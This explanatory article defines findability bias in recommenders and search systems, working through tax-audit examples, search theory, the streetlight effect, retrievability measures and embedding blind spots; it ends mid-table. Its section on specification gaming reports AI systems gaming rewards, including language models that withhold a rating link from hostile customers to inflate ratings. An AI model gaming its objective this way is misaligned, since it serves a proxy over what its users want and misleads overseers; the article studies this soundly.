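# Findability bias: when AI recommenders surface what is easy to find rather than what matters

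## What findability bias is

Findability bias is a fault in systems that pick a few items out of many for people to act on. A system has this bias when it favors items that are easy to retrieve, detect or confirm more than differences in the items' value and in the resources needed to find them would justify. The items may be documents, tax returns, patients or military targets.

Suppose a tax inspector has twenty working days this month and uses software that recommends which returns to open. The software lists twenty small, obvious cases of suspected fraud, such as an expense with no receipt or a child who appears on two parents' returns. Each takes a day to check and brings in about $500 if the fraud is real. Nineteen are real, so the inspector recovers about $9,500. The same pile includes the return of a company that hides $2 million of tax behind a chain of subsidiaries. Checking it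 would take ten days, with perhaps a 40% chance of proving anything. The software leaves it off the list every month.

Those figures are invented, but a study of real tax data found a similar pattern. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, Black (2022) used US Internal Revenue Service records for 2010 to 2014 and found that more flexible machine-learning classifiers shifted audits from high-income to middle-income taxpayers.

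### The basic terms

The *value* of an item is what acting on it is worth to the people the system serves. For the inspector that means dollars recovered; in a hospital it might mean deaths averted. *Findability* is how likely a given system is to retrieve, detect or confirm the item with a given effort. It depends on the system as much as on the item, since a fraud a receipt-matching program cannot detect may be obvious to an accountant who reads foreign company filings. The *shortlist* is the set of items the system recommends, and the *budget* limits either the number of items (twenty returns) or the total amount of work (twenty days). The *hit rate* is the share of shortlisted items that prove real when someone checks them, here 95%.

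An *oracle* is an imaginary selector with access to every item's true value, used as a benchmark. Given the same twenty days, an oracle would spend ten on the company and ten on real small frauds, and would recover $2,005,000. No actual system can match that, so a fairer comparison is with a selector that has only the odds. It would also list the company and ten small frauds, and would recover $804,750 on average (40% of $2 million plus 95% of $5,000). That is about 85 times what the software recovers for the same effort. If the company had hidden only $10,000, the software would have been right to skip it, because ten days on the company would recover an expected $4,000, compared with $4,750 from ten days on small frauds.

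### Where ease enters a recommender

A recommender works in stages, and ease of finding can affect the result at any of them. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes the design now standard on media and shopping platforms. The platform logs what users do. One model uses those logs to quickly pick candidates from a very large catalogue, a slower and more expressive model ranks them, and users' reactions to the ranking become new training data. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) describes the same cycle as a loop of prediction, interaction and retraining. Software for fraud or document search follows roughly the same sequence, with an inspector's or reader's verdict in place of a click.

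Findability bias can enter a recommender at several stages. Cash takings, unlike wages, often leave no record, so they may never enter the data. The *retriever* scores stored documents against a query and returns the top few. It favours items whose wording or features resemble the query, so items that are harder to match drop out before anyone considers their worth. The scoring model learns from past choices, and De Pasquale and colleagues warn that such models can systematically underestimate niche interests and creators who had little exposure before. When someone checks the results, a missing receipt can be settled in a day, but an inquiry into subsidiaries may run out of time and be filed as "nothing found". The system then retrains on these verdicts, which exist only for the items someone chose to check (the problem of *selective labels*), so one round of easy finds makes another more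 likely.

Fixing one stage may therefore achieve very little. For example, even the best ranking model cannot recover a tax return that the retriever has already dropped.

### Specification gaming and the number confirmed

Because value is often slow or difficult to measure, developers usually train a system on a *proxy objective*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the value the system's owners want. Sometimes a system scores well on the proxy but misses what people wanted from it. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an article from the AI company DeepMind, defines this as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of its examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it according to the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block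 over instead. In another, a boat in a racing game earned a reward for hitting green blocks along the course, and it went round in circles hitting the same blocks. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the fault to the task specification, since the learning algorithm did what it was supposed to do.

The number of frauds confirmed is a proxy of this kind. An office can count it every month, and when all frauds are about the same size, it ranks shortlists the same way dollars would. But frauds differ in size. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a proxy as misspecified whenever it doesn't preserve the true objective's order of preference. Let *p* be the chance of confirming an item and *v* its value if real. The expected number confirmed is the sum of *p* over the shortlist, which doesn't depend on the size of the frauds, whereas the expected value is the sum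 of *p* × *v*.

| Shortlist for twenty days | Expected number confirmed | Expected hit rate | Expected recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty small frauds | 19 | 95% | $9,500 |
| The company and ten small frauds | 9.9 | 90% | $804,750 |

A system that learns to maximise either the number confirmed or the hit rate will drop the company. This can happen without anyone intending it, and nobody could detect it from the monthly figures.

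Current language models do game specifications. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes eight tasks in which a model can score highly by doing something its users would not want. In the task closest to findability bias, the model is a customer-service agent told to share a rating link at the end of each conversation, and the researchers measure how much more often it withholds the link from a belligerent customer than from a friendly one. A model that does this gets good ratings by seeking them mainly from the easy customers. All the frontier models in the study, which date from 2025, gamed most of the eight tasks at least some of the time. In four pairs of open models, the version with reinforcement learning for reasoning (training by reward on problems such as mathematics and code) gamed 32% to 170% more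 often than the version without it.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) reports a similar result from small text-based puzzles with a visible reward and a hidden safety objective. Training directly on the visible reward widened the gap between reward and safety, because the models were competent enough at the start to settle into strategies that already earned reward before they discovered safer ones. Software that is already good at finding small frauds could plausibly settle in the same way. Neither experiment had a model choose a shortlist under a budget, so they support the mechanism but don't show how common findability bias is.

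Specification gaming is only one cause of the bias. A search engine whose index omits scanned pages will miss what they contain, regardless of its training objective.

### The streetlight effect

The idea is much older than AI recommenders and goes back to a joke in which a policeman finds a drunk searching under a streetlight for something he dropped elsewhere. The drunk explains that the light is better here. In *Joke*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Garson O'Toole (2013) gives the earliest printed version he knew of, from the *Boston Herald* of May 24, 1924. In it, a man on his hands and knees in Copley Square tells an officer that he lost a $2 bill on Atlantic Avenue. An earlier message, also headed *Joke*, reproduces a version about a five-dollar bill from the scouting magazine *Boys' Life* of October 1932, and one from a 1945 joke dictionary that has both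 the drunk and the lamppost.

The philosopher Abraham Kaplan brought the story into the methodology of social science in 1964 as "the principle of the drunkard's search", and complained that it spoiled much of the effort in behavioral research. The journalist David H. Freedman named it the "streetlight effect" in a 2010 book and an accompanying Discover article, *Why Scientific Studies Are So Often Wrong*. His main example is really about a bad proxy. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that steadied the heartbeat, an effect they could measure at once. Cardiologists didn't realize until the early 1990s that the drugs were also killing patients, about 56,000 a year by Freedman's figure.

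The streetlight effect was mostly a figure of speech until Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) modeled and tested it in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*. In their model, several people each choose a project in each of two rounds. Every project pays a low, medium or high amount, but nobody knows in advance which, and after the first round everyone sees what the chosen projects paid. Suppose there are five people and five projects, with payoffs of 0, 6 and 10 at probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Without any data, each person tries a different project in the first round, and everyone chooses the best of those in the second. Each person earns about 12.3 on average over the two rounds, and the group has a 67% chance of finding a project that pays 10.

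Now suppose everyone learns at the start that one particular project yields 6. An unknown project yields 3.8 on average, so a player who tries one gives up an average of 2.2 in the first round for a 20% chance of earning 4 more in the second, which is worth only 0.8. All five players therefore choose the 6 twice, earn 12 each, and never find a 10. The group does worse even though the information is accurate and every player is rational, because a player who explores bears the whole expected loss but shares the discovery with everyone.

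In the laboratory experiment, revealing a medium-value project lowered group payoffs by 5% and the likelihood of finding the best outcome by 56%. Revealing a low-value project had no significant effect, and revealing a high-value one helped. Hoelzemann and colleagues also looked at genetic research on 3,864 diseases. If scientists had found a promising but second-rate gene for a disease before 2000, a later major breakthrough was 16 percentage points less likely than if the early finds had all been poor. These results concern separate people who can each benefit from what the others' attempts reveal, and the effect was weaker where they had to compete for the rewards. A single recommender that plans a whole shortlist could avoid this problem, but only if its objective includes the value of the information gained from a search.

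The drunk in the joke is foolish because he knows he dropped what he is looking for somewhere else. The blog post *Looking under the lamppost* (The Universe of Disco, 2023) points out that someone who doesn't know where their wallet is is right to start under the lamp, as long as they are willing to try the dark alley later. The inspector's software never goes on to search the places where information is harder to find.

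### An unsettled term

"Findability bias" has no agreed meaning, and information retrieval, the field that studies search engines, uses "findability" more narrowly. There it concerns a user who already has a particular document in mind. Sinha, Mall and Roy (2023), in *Findability*, define it for a document *d* as

f(d) = (1/|Q_d|) × Σ ξ(p, c)

where Q_d is the set of queries that *d* answers, *p* is the rank of *d* in the results for each query, and *c* is the rank at which users stop looking. The function ξ expresses convenience. In their experiments it equals 1/*p* down to rank 100 and zero below that. A document that comes first for one of its queries, second for another and 150th for a third scores (1 + ½ + 0)/3, or 0.5. The related measure of *retrievability*, which Roy, Carevic and Mayr (2022), in *Studying Retrievability of Publications and Datasets in an Integrated Retrieval System*,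 apply to a digital library, counts how often a document reaches the top results over a large set of queries, relevant or not.

Sinha and colleagues use the phrase "findability bias" for the inequality of these scores across a collection. They measure it with the Gini coefficient, an index from economics that runs from 0 (every document is equally findable) to 1 (one document has all the findability). The measure does not include the documents' value. In the sense used here, inequality by itself is harmless, because nobody loses anything if the hard-to-find documents are also the worthless ones, even if the Gini coefficient is high.

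### Popularity, inaccuracy and unfairness

Popularity bias is the most similar bias, and researchers also disagree about its definition. *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems* (Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues, 2023) reports one definition, in which a system recommends popular items even more often than their popularity would warrant. It also describes a field test at a North American retailer, where a recommender increased sales of niche products but increased sales of popular ones more. Popular things tend to leave many records, so the two biases often occur together. They differ in the inspector's case, where nobody has heard of the twenty small taxpayers and the company may be a household name. *Bounded Rationality in Scholarly Knowledge Discovery* (2017) distinguishes the two biases in people who cite papers, patents and legal opinions. These people pay more attention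 to documents that are easier to find and, other things being equal, also favor those that already have many citations.

Findability bias also differs from plain inaccuracy. Fraud software that misjudged returns at random would miss large and small frauds alike. Better predictions would fix that, but they wouldn't help the inspector, whose software already had the odds right. De Pasquale and colleagues make a related point about online platforms, where even a perfectly accurate scoring model can leave exposure very unequal because attention concentrates at the top of a list and small differences in score become large differences in visibility.

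Unfairness between groups concerns who bears the burden of a system's choices. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) estimate that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of non-Black taxpayers, although it does not use race to select them. This disparity would be troubling even if every audit went to the most valuable case, and a system can ignore large frauds without burdening one group more than another. Here the two problems seem to overlap. Among people who claim the earned income tax credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, Elzayn and colleagues trace much of the disparity to a decision to prioritize overclaimed credits over other kinds of underpayment. If the IRS targeted total underreported tax instead, and audited the same number of these claimants, a smaller share of those audited would be Black. Each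 audit would cost more, but the audits would detect more unpaid tax.

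## When ease of finding should count

Checking things costs money, and the people a recommender serves rarely have enough to check everything. An inspector who spends a month on a hard case and proves nothing could have spent that month settling easy cases. Preferring easy items is therefore often correct, and search theory, the mathematical study of where to look for hidden things, helps determine when this is the case.

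The case for counting ease of finding is strongest when there is one object to find and its value doesn't depend on where it is. *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (Lidbetter, 2025) describes the solution, which Blackwell and Black reached independently by the mid-1960s. Let *p* be the chance that the object is in a given place, *q* the chance that one look there will find it if it is there, and *t* the time a look takes. To minimize the average time to find the object, the searcher should look next where *p* × *q* / *t* is highest, and revise *p* after each failed look.

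Suppose the drunk from the joke doesn't know where he dropped his wallet. He thinks there is a 40% chance it is under the lamp and a 60% chance it is in the dark alley. A look under the lamp takes five minutes and has a 90% chance of finding the wallet if it is there. A look in the alley takes ten minutes and has a 30% chance. His chance of success per minute is 7.2% under the lamp and 1.8% in the alley, so he should start under the lamp even though the wallet is probably in the alley. If he finds nothing, the chance that the wallet is under the lamp drops to about 6%, and he should then look in the alley three times before trying the lamp again.

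This advantage can disappear when someone has hidden the object. Lidbetter reviews games in which a hider wants to delay the searcher as long as possible. If a search is equally likely to find the object wherever it is hidden, the hider does best to choose each place with probability proportional to the time it takes to search. Every place then offers the same chance of success per minute. The searcher can do no better than to pick a starting place at random, again in proportion to search time, and go round the others from there. Tax evaders are hiders of this kind, at least when they know how the tax office searches.

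The case for ease also depends on every find being worth the same, and in most shortlists the values differ.

### Ranking under a budget

Let *p* and *v* again be an item's chance of confirmation and its value if real, and let *c* be the cost of checking it. The problem is to choose the items with the largest total of *p* × *v* while keeping the total of *c* within the budget. The solution is to rank items by

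(*p* × *v*) / *c*

and work down the list until the budget runs out. If a listed item returned less per day than one left off, moving days from the first to the second would raise the total. Where the budget is a number of items, every item uses up one place and the ranking is simply by *p* × *v*. *Treatment Allocation under Uncertain Costs* (2021) derives a similar rule for programs such as subsidized insurance, where nobody knows in advance how much each recipient will cost. The best feasible policy ranks people by expected benefit divided by expected cost.

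Favoring items that use few resources is a poor substitute for ranking by this ratio. In *Ratios and allocation*, Weinstein and Zeckhauser list five projects with net benefits of 20, 60, 100, 40 and 30, which use 20, 30, 40, 10 and 40 units of a resource. With 80 units available, someone who starts with the projects that use the fewest units gets a benefit of 120 and has 20 units left, too few for either remaining project. Ranking by the ratio uses all 80 units and gets 200. The ratio doesn't always give the best result, because projects and audits can't be split and another combination may fit the budget better. But the loss is less than the expected value of the first item that doesn't fit, which is small when the budget covers many items.

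Suppose a tax office has 100 possible frauds to check. Ninety are worth $1,000 each, and a check has a 90% chance of confirming one. The other ten are worth $20,000 each, with a 20% chance. On average, ten checks of small frauds confirm nine and yield $9,000, while ten checks of large ones confirm two and yield $40,000. If all checks cost the same, the large frauds are the better choice unless their chance of confirmation falls below 4.5%. If the office switched from small frauds to large ones, its hit rate would fall from 90% to 20%.

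The answer changes if a large fraud takes more than about 4.4 times as long to check as a small one. A small check returns $900 on average and a large one $4,000, so beyond that point small checks return more per day. The table assumes that a small check takes one day and that the office has just enough time to check all ten large frauds.

| Days per large check | Budget in days | Expected recovery, small frauds only | Expected recovery, large frauds only |
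|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | $9,000 | $40,000 |
| 4 | 40 | $36,000 | $40,000 |
| 5 | 50 | $45,000 | $40,000 |

In general, the harder item deserves the place if it is more valuable by a larger factor than its disadvantages in probability and cost multiplied together. Here the large frauds are worth 20 times as much and are 4.5 times less likely to be confirmed, so they deserve the place if their cost is less than about 4.4 times as high.

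Even if each large fraud takes five days to check, the large frauds still belong on the list, below the small ones. An office with 100 days should check all ninety small frauds and then two large ones. Software that never lists a large fraud has a findability bias, even though its first ninety choices were right.

The formula already gives ease its full weight through *p* and *c*, so a system can go wrong by counting it again. Suppose one model estimates the expected recovery from each return, and a later stage multiplies that estimate by the model's confidence that the fraud is real. The score is now *p* × *p* × *v*, which comes to 810 for a small fraud and 800 for a large one. The small frauds move to the top even when all checks cost the same, although each stage looks reasonable by itself.

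### Weitzman's rule for costly search

Sometimes people need only the best item they can find, such as the cheapest supplier or a single manufacturing process. The economist Martin Weitzman solved a version of this problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). A searcher called Pandora faces several closed boxes, each containing a reward. She knows how likely each possible amount is, but she must pay to open a box and see what it holds. She can stop at any time, and she keeps only the largest reward she has found.

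The solution gives each box a *reservation value* (Weitzman's term is "reservation price"). This is the amount *z* that Pandora would need to have in hand already to be indifferent between opening the box and leaving it closed. If *V* is the unknown reward and *c* the cost of opening the box, then *z* satisfies

E[max(*V* − *z*, 0)] = *c*

The left side is the average improvement on *z* that the box offers, counting a worse reward as no improvement. Pandora should open boxes in order of reservation value, highest first, and stop when the best reward she has found exceeds the reservation value of every closed box.

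In Weitzman's example, a company can use only one of two new production processes, alpha and omega. Developing alpha costs 15 and will save the company either 100 or 55, with equal chances. Developing omega costs 20 and has a 20% chance of saving 240, but otherwise saves nothing. Weitzman also includes delays and interest, omitted here to keep the arithmetic short.

- For alpha, 0.5 × (100 − *z*) = 15, which gives *z* = 70.
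- For omega, 0.2 × (240 − *z*) = 20, which gives *z* = 140.

The company should therefore try omega first, although alpha is cheaper and has a higher average reward. If omega succeeds, the company can stop and save the 15 it would have spent developing alpha. Starting with omega is worth 78 on average, compared with 75 for starting with alpha. The difference of 3 is omega's 20% chance of success multiplied by the 15 saved. With delays and interest included, starting with omega is still worth more, at 56.3 compared with 55.9. Weitzman writes, "Low-probability high-payoff situations should be prime candidates for early investigation".

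Alpha's worse outcome doesn't affect its place in the order. If that outcome were 0 instead of 55, Alpha's reservation value would still be 70, because Pandora opens a box early only in the hope of a reward good enough to end the search.

For a box that contains *v* with probability *p* and is otherwise empty, the formula reduces to *z* = *v* − *c*/*p*. If every box has the same *v*, the best one to open first has the highest chance of success per dollar, which is also the rule for finding a lost wallet.

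Filling a shortlist is a different problem, because every confirmed item counts. Suppose an inspector's day costs $100 and a large fraud takes five days to investigate. The reservation value is about $889 for a small fraud and $17,500 for a large one, so a reporter who wants one big case for a story should start with the large frauds. The tax office, however, keeps the money from every fraud it proves. With a limited budget, it should start with the small frauds, because they return an expected $9 per dollar spent, compared with $8 for the large ones.

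Weitzman's rule also assumes that Pandora may open as many boxes as she is willing to pay for. If the company could develop only one process, it should choose alpha, which is worth 62.5 on average after costs, compared with 28 for omega. Trying long shots early makes sense only if there is something to fall back on, and a fixed number of checks can leave no fallback.

### The streetlight experiment

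Both rules assume a single decision-maker is searching, but the streetlight effect arises among several people who can see each other's results. Hoelzemann and colleagues tested it in an online experiment with 180 participants, run through the University of Vienna in December 2024.

Participants played in groups of five. In each round, five mountains each hid one gem, which was a topaz with 60% probability, a ruby with 20% or a diamond with 20%. In some rounds a topaz was worth 1, a ruby 6 and a diamond 11. Players took turns choosing a mountain, seeing the others' choices but not the gems. Then everyone saw the gems in the chosen mountains and chose again. Each player earned the value of both choices, and in the main version, players who chose the same mountain each received its full value. Some groups started with no information, while others saw the gem in one mountain before they began.

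Groups with no information found a diamond in every round that had one. Groups shown a ruby at the start found a diamond in only 45.5% of such rounds. They explored 45% of the unknown mountains, compared with 83% for groups with no information. Groups shown a ruby earned about €4.80 more than groups with no information in the first period, but about €8 less in the second because they had discovered fewer diamonds.

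As in the researchers' model, exploring left the player worse off on average but benefited the group. With gems worth 1, 6 (a ruby) and 11 (a diamond), a player who tries an unknown mountain instead of taking the ruby loses 1 on average over the two periods. The group as a whole gains 3 on average, because once one player finds a diamond, all five can take one.

Competition weakened the effect. When only the first three players to choose a mountain could earn anything from it, revealing a ruby still reduced exploration by about 20 percentage points and diamond discoveries by about 24, though the statistical evidence for the drop in discoveries was weaker. It no longer reduced earnings significantly. When only the first player could earn anything, groups explored just as much with the ruby as without it.

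The genetic data show a similar pattern. In 1982 researchers found a moderate link between Tangier disease, which causes very low levels of HDL cholesterol, and a gene called APOA1. They did not identify the gene responsible, ABCA1, until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, an inherited colon disorder, produced only weak leads. Scientists searched more widely and found its cause in 1991. Across the larger sample, a moderate early finding made a later breakthrough about 17 percentage points less likely for the diseases with the fewest researchers, but had no significant effect for those with the most.

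Some diseases may have no better gene to find, in which case staying with the middling one would be sensible. To account for this, Hoelzemann and colleagues repeated the analysis using only diseases for which scientists had found a high-value gene by 2019. Middling early finds were still associated with longer delays.

### Uncertain values, changeable costs and learning

The ranking rule takes *p*, *v* and *c* as known, but a real system has to estimate them. Suppose the office has checked so few large frauds that its software estimates their chance of confirmation at 4% instead of the true 20%. The expected value of a large fraud falls to $800, below the $900 for a small one. Even when the checks cost the same, the software wrongly ranks small frauds first because its estimate of *p* is too low, although the formula is correct.

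Language models have trouble with these estimates too. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) found in *Calibrate-Then-Act* that even a small model, Qwen3-8B, could follow the best policy in a simple box-opening problem when it had the probabilities. On factual questions, however, a model's stated confidence was a very poor guide to whether its answer was right. The calibration error, or gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.618 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adjusting the stated confidence against past results reduced the error to 0.029.

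A better estimate may be worth paying for, but only if it could change the choice. Suppose a return takes a day to check and is equally likely to yield nothing or $2,000, while the next-best use of that day would recover $900. Without more information, the office should check the return, for an average gain of $100 over the alternative. If it could learn the yield first, it would check the return only if it would yield $2,000, and the average gain would rise to $550. The information is therefore worth up to $450. If the return would yield either $5,000 or $7,000, the information would be worth nothing, because the office would check the return anyway.

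*Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* (Fisch, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to software that decides which AI model should answer a question. The router starts with a rough estimate of how well each model will do, and gets a more accurate one, which takes more resources, only where Weitzman's kind of calculation favors it. In a test with three models, two of which could look up documents, the combined loss from poor choices and the resources used for estimation averaged 0.118. It was 0.150 with rough estimates alone and 0.141 when the router always got the accurate ones. The selective router used less than half as many resources on estimates as the router that always got accurate ones.

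The money or time a search takes can also change, often because of policy. Genes with a counterpart in laboratory mice are cheaper to study, and Hoelzemann and colleagues found that they entered the scientific literature 2.6 years earlier than other genes. A breakthrough on a disease was less likely when more of these genes happened to be middling candidates for it. Hoelzemann and colleagues recommend public "floodlights" such as the Human Genome Project, which make it easier to search everywhere. In the tax example, specialist staff or better company records might cut the time for a large check from five days to four, which would raise its return from $800 to $1,000 a day, enough to overtake the small frauds. Software that treats today's checking times as fixed may rank the returns correctly and still give the office no reason to make that investment.

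The rule also doesn't account for what a searcher learns about other items from a hard search. Weitzman thought it plausible that, other things being equal, a searcher should prefer a box whose reward is closely related to the others', but found it hard to turn this into a simple rule. Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, later showed that reservation prices remain optimal for many ways of learning during the search. *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2023) studies a version of the rule that recalculates these prices after each box is opened.

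The value of such learning can be much larger than the value of the first find. Suppose all ten large frauds use the same tax scheme, and the office has a 20% chance of being able to prove all of them and an 80% chance of being able to prove none. Each takes five days, and the office has 50 days. If the office applies the ranking rule to one return at a time, it chooses fifty small frauds and recovers $45,000 on average. If it instead starts with one large fraud, it can pursue the other nine if it succeeds, or spend the remaining 45 days on small ones if it fails. This plan recovers $72,400 on average, even though the first check fails four times out of five.

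## Search ranking and the documents it rarely returns

Nobody can estimate how useful each of millions of documents is for each question, so the retriever first narrows the collection to perhaps a hundred candidates by comparing the query with the documents' text. Since 2008, researchers have been measuring which documents this step repeatedly leaves out.

### Keyword search and embedding search

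Keyword search uses an index that lists the documents containing each word. The search engine looks up the words in a query and gives each listed document a score. In BM25, a standard scoring formula, a document gains points for every query word it contains, and more points if the word is rare in the collection or appears several times in the document. The formula also adjusts for length, so that long documents don't score higher merely because they contain more words. The engine then shows the documents with the highest scores.

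If an investigator searches a company's files for "hidden profits", a memo that says "keep the surplus in the Jersey entity" scores zero because it shares no words with the query.

Embedding search, also called dense retrieval, can find such a memo. A language model converts each document in advance into an *embedding*, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers that serve as coordinates in space. Training places queries near the texts that answer them. At search time the model also converts the query into an embedding, and the engine returns the documents with the closest embeddings, usually judged by the angle between them. The drawback is that the model has to compress a whole document into one position before anyone has asked a question about it.

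Neither method is always better. *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* (Velev and Spitz, 2026) compared 33 retrievers on seven datasets. The embedding model NV-Embed-v2 came first on four of them. SPLADE-v3, which uses a language model to choose and weight the words in a keyword index, came close and was much faster. The retrievers also failed on different queries, so one may easily find a document that another misses.

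### Retrievability and the Gini coefficient

Azzopardi and Vinay introduced retrievability in 2008. Wilkie and Azzopardi (2014), in *A Retrievability Analysis*, give the score of a document *d* as

r(d) = Σ o_q × f(k_dq, c)

The sum runs over a very large set of queries. For each query *q*, o_q is a weight for how likely people are to use it, k_dq is the document's rank in the results, and *c* is again the rank at which users stop looking. In the usual version, *f* is 1 if the document is among the first *c* results and 0 otherwise, so with equal weights the score is the number of queries that return the document in the first *c* results.

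Suppose a collection has five documents, and people enter ten different queries and read only the first two results for each. They then read 20 results in total, counting repeats.

| Document | Times in the top two | Cumulative share of documents | Cumulative share of places |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 20% | 0% |
| B | 1 | 40% | 5% |
| C | 3 | 60% | 20% |
| D | 6 | 80% | 50% |
| E | 10 | 100% | 100% |

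The *Lorenz curve* plots the last column against the one before it. If every document appeared four times, the curve would be a straight diagonal. The more unequal the scores, the further it sags below that line. The Gini coefficient is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the whole area under the diagonal. Here the area under the curve is

0.2 × (0 + 0.025 + 0.125 + 0.35 + 0.75) = 0.25

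and the area under the diagonal is 0.5, so the Gini coefficient is (0.5 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.5. With only five documents this ratio can't exceed 0.8, even if one document takes every place. Some researchers therefore multiply it by N/(N − 1), where N is the number of documents, which gives 0.625 here. In a large collection the correction makes almost no difference.

The result depends heavily on how far down the list people read. If everyone read all five results, each document would score 10 and the Gini coefficient would be 0.

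### Low scores and real difficulty

A low retrievability score is a useful warning only if the document is hard to find. Traub, Samar and colleagues tested this in *Querylog-based Assessment of Retrievability Bias in a Large Newspaper Corpus* (2016), using 102.7 million items from the newspaper archive of the National Library of the Netherlands. They sorted the documents into four groups by retrievability and drew 1,000 from each. For each sampled document, they made a query from two or three of its most frequent words and recorded its rank in the results.

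Their measure was the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the document always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. It rose from 0.19 in the least retrievable group to 0.45 in the most retrievable. When they based the groups on queries from the library's actual users, it rose from 0.17 to 0.38, though the difference between the top two groups was not statistically significant. Documents with low retrievability scores were therefore harder to find, even for someone whose query suited them.

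The Gini coefficients from the same archive are harder to interpret. With real queries and ten results per query, they were 0.97 to 0.98, and at least 95% of the documents never appeared. But the 957,239 queries could return at most 9.6 million of the 102.7 million documents, so more than 90% would never have appeared even if no document had been returned twice. Among documents that appeared at least once, the coefficient was only 0.40 to 0.46.

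Traub and colleagues used the same search formula to calculate the scores and to look for the documents, but many people reach a library's documents through an outside search engine. Jahani, Azzopardi and Sanderson (2024), in *Measuring the retrievability of digital library content using analytics data*, used three years of Google data to study the Analysis and Policy Observatory, a library of about 36,000 policy documents from Australia and New Zealand. They first calculated retrievability the traditional way, by running two-word phrases from the documents through BM25, and found no correlation with retrievability through Google. When they used real Google queries instead, the correlation was mild. The choice of queries and the ranking method both affected the result, so the library could not have learned much about public access by testing its own index with artificial queries.

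About 24% of the library's documents did not appear for any recorded Google query. The researchers searched by title for 110 of these and could not find 17 of them on Google, although each turned up on at least one other search engine. The other 93 were in Google's index, but people were very unlikely to find them unless they already knew the title.

### Blind spots in embedding search

Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *With Argus Eyes*, measure a similar problem in embedding models. Their *Retrieval Probability Score* (RPS) estimates how reliably a retriever finds an entity, such as a person, place or building, from things related to it. To calculate the score for a particular church, they first take related entities from Wikidata, a public database of facts. One might be Romanesque architecture. The opening paragraph of its Wikipedia article supplies the query. They then mix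 the church's own opening paragraph with 799 others about entities that have no direct link to Romanesque architecture in the database, and the retriever ranks all 800. The test counts as a hit if the church is in the top 50. The score is the share of hits over all the related entities:

RPS_k(x) = (1/|T_x|) × Σ Hit_k(x, t)

where *x* is the target, T_x is its set of related entities *t*, and *k* is the number of results, here 50.

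Contriever, a widely used embedding model, averaged about 0.11. Ranking the paragraphs at random would give 50/800, or about 0.06, so Contriever did less than twice as well as chance. The score doesn't imply an 89% failure rate on ordinary searches, because a paragraph about Romanesque architecture is a vague query for one particular church, and a real user would usually give more detail. But the competing paragraphs had no direct link to the query, so a good retriever should have beaten chance by much more.

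Entities with low scores tended to lie in the same regions of the embedding space. Taghavi and colleagues trained simple statistical models to predict an entity's score from its embedding, and the predictions correlated with the measured scores at 0.64 to 0.78 across eight retrievers. The owner of a collection could therefore look for likely blind spots before building the index. Rottach, Rudman and colleagues (2025) also found in *From Topology to Retrieval* that the geometry around a document's embedding helps predict whether queries will retrieve it often or rarely.

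Taghavi and colleagues' repair method, ARGUS, works in four steps:

1. Software picks out the names in each document.
2. The prediction model estimates an RPS for each name and flags those below 0.3.
3. A keyword search fetches two opening paragraphs from Wikipedia for each flagged name.
4. The system adds this background to copies of the document, which it indexes beside the original. Alternatively, a language model works the background into a single extra copy.

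The researchers measured the gains with nDCG, a score out of 100 that is higher when relevant documents rank near the top. Adding the paragraphs directly raised the average score by 3.4 points on BRIGHT, a benchmark of difficult searches, and by 6.8 and 1.7 points on two other benchmarks. The gain on BRIGHT is large relative to the starting scores, which ranged from 6 to 16 for the first ten results. Contriever's score, for example, rose from 9.8 to 14.9.

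Part of the benefit came from choosing which names to explain. On three BRIGHT subjects, the retriever BGE-M3 scored 10.4 without any additions, 10.9 with random Wikipedia passages, 12.6 with background on every name and 13.9 with ARGUS. However, ARGUS selected broadly, flagging 95% of the names in BRIGHT for this retriever. When the researchers capped extra copies at 20 per 100 documents, the score rose only to 10.8.

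ARGUS chooses names by predicted difficulty and ignores value. An archive with room for only a few extra copies would do better to use them for documents that are both important and hard to find.

### Search-by-answer bias

An embedding model can also rank a document higher because it contains an answer that the underlying language model was already likely to give. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) tested this with pairs of short passages in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*. One query is about Mukul Roy's country of citizenship, and the expected answer is India.

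In the first contrast, one passage says that Roy is a citizen of India and the other says that he is a citizen of Bulgaria. Both address the question in the same words, so a retriever that matched only the person and the type of fact would have no basis for ranking one above the other. In the second contrast, one passage says that Roy is a citizen of Bulgaria and the other says that he died in India. The passage about his death contains the expected answer, India, but is not about citizenship.

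The researchers measured how much more probability the model assigned to "India" than to "Bulgaria" as the completion of "Mukul Roy is a citizen of". They compared this difference with the difference between the passages' retrieval scores, using 1,000 examples per retriever.

| Retriever | Correlation, first contrast | Preferred the expected answer | Correlation, second contrast | Preferred the wrong type of fact |
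|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 0.21 | 62.5% | 0.19 | 36.6% |
| Spider | 0.29 | 66.9% | 0.22 | 40.6% |
| Spider-NQ | 0.41 | 75.0% | 0.30 | 42.5% |
| Spider-Trivia | 0.48 | 75.5% | 0.26 | 39.8% |
| Contriever | 0.29 | 72.3% | 0.13 | 38.2% |
| E5-large | 0.45 | 91.5% | 0.30 | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 0.52 | 90.9% | 0.28 | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.47 | 94.6% | 0.29 | 65.0% |

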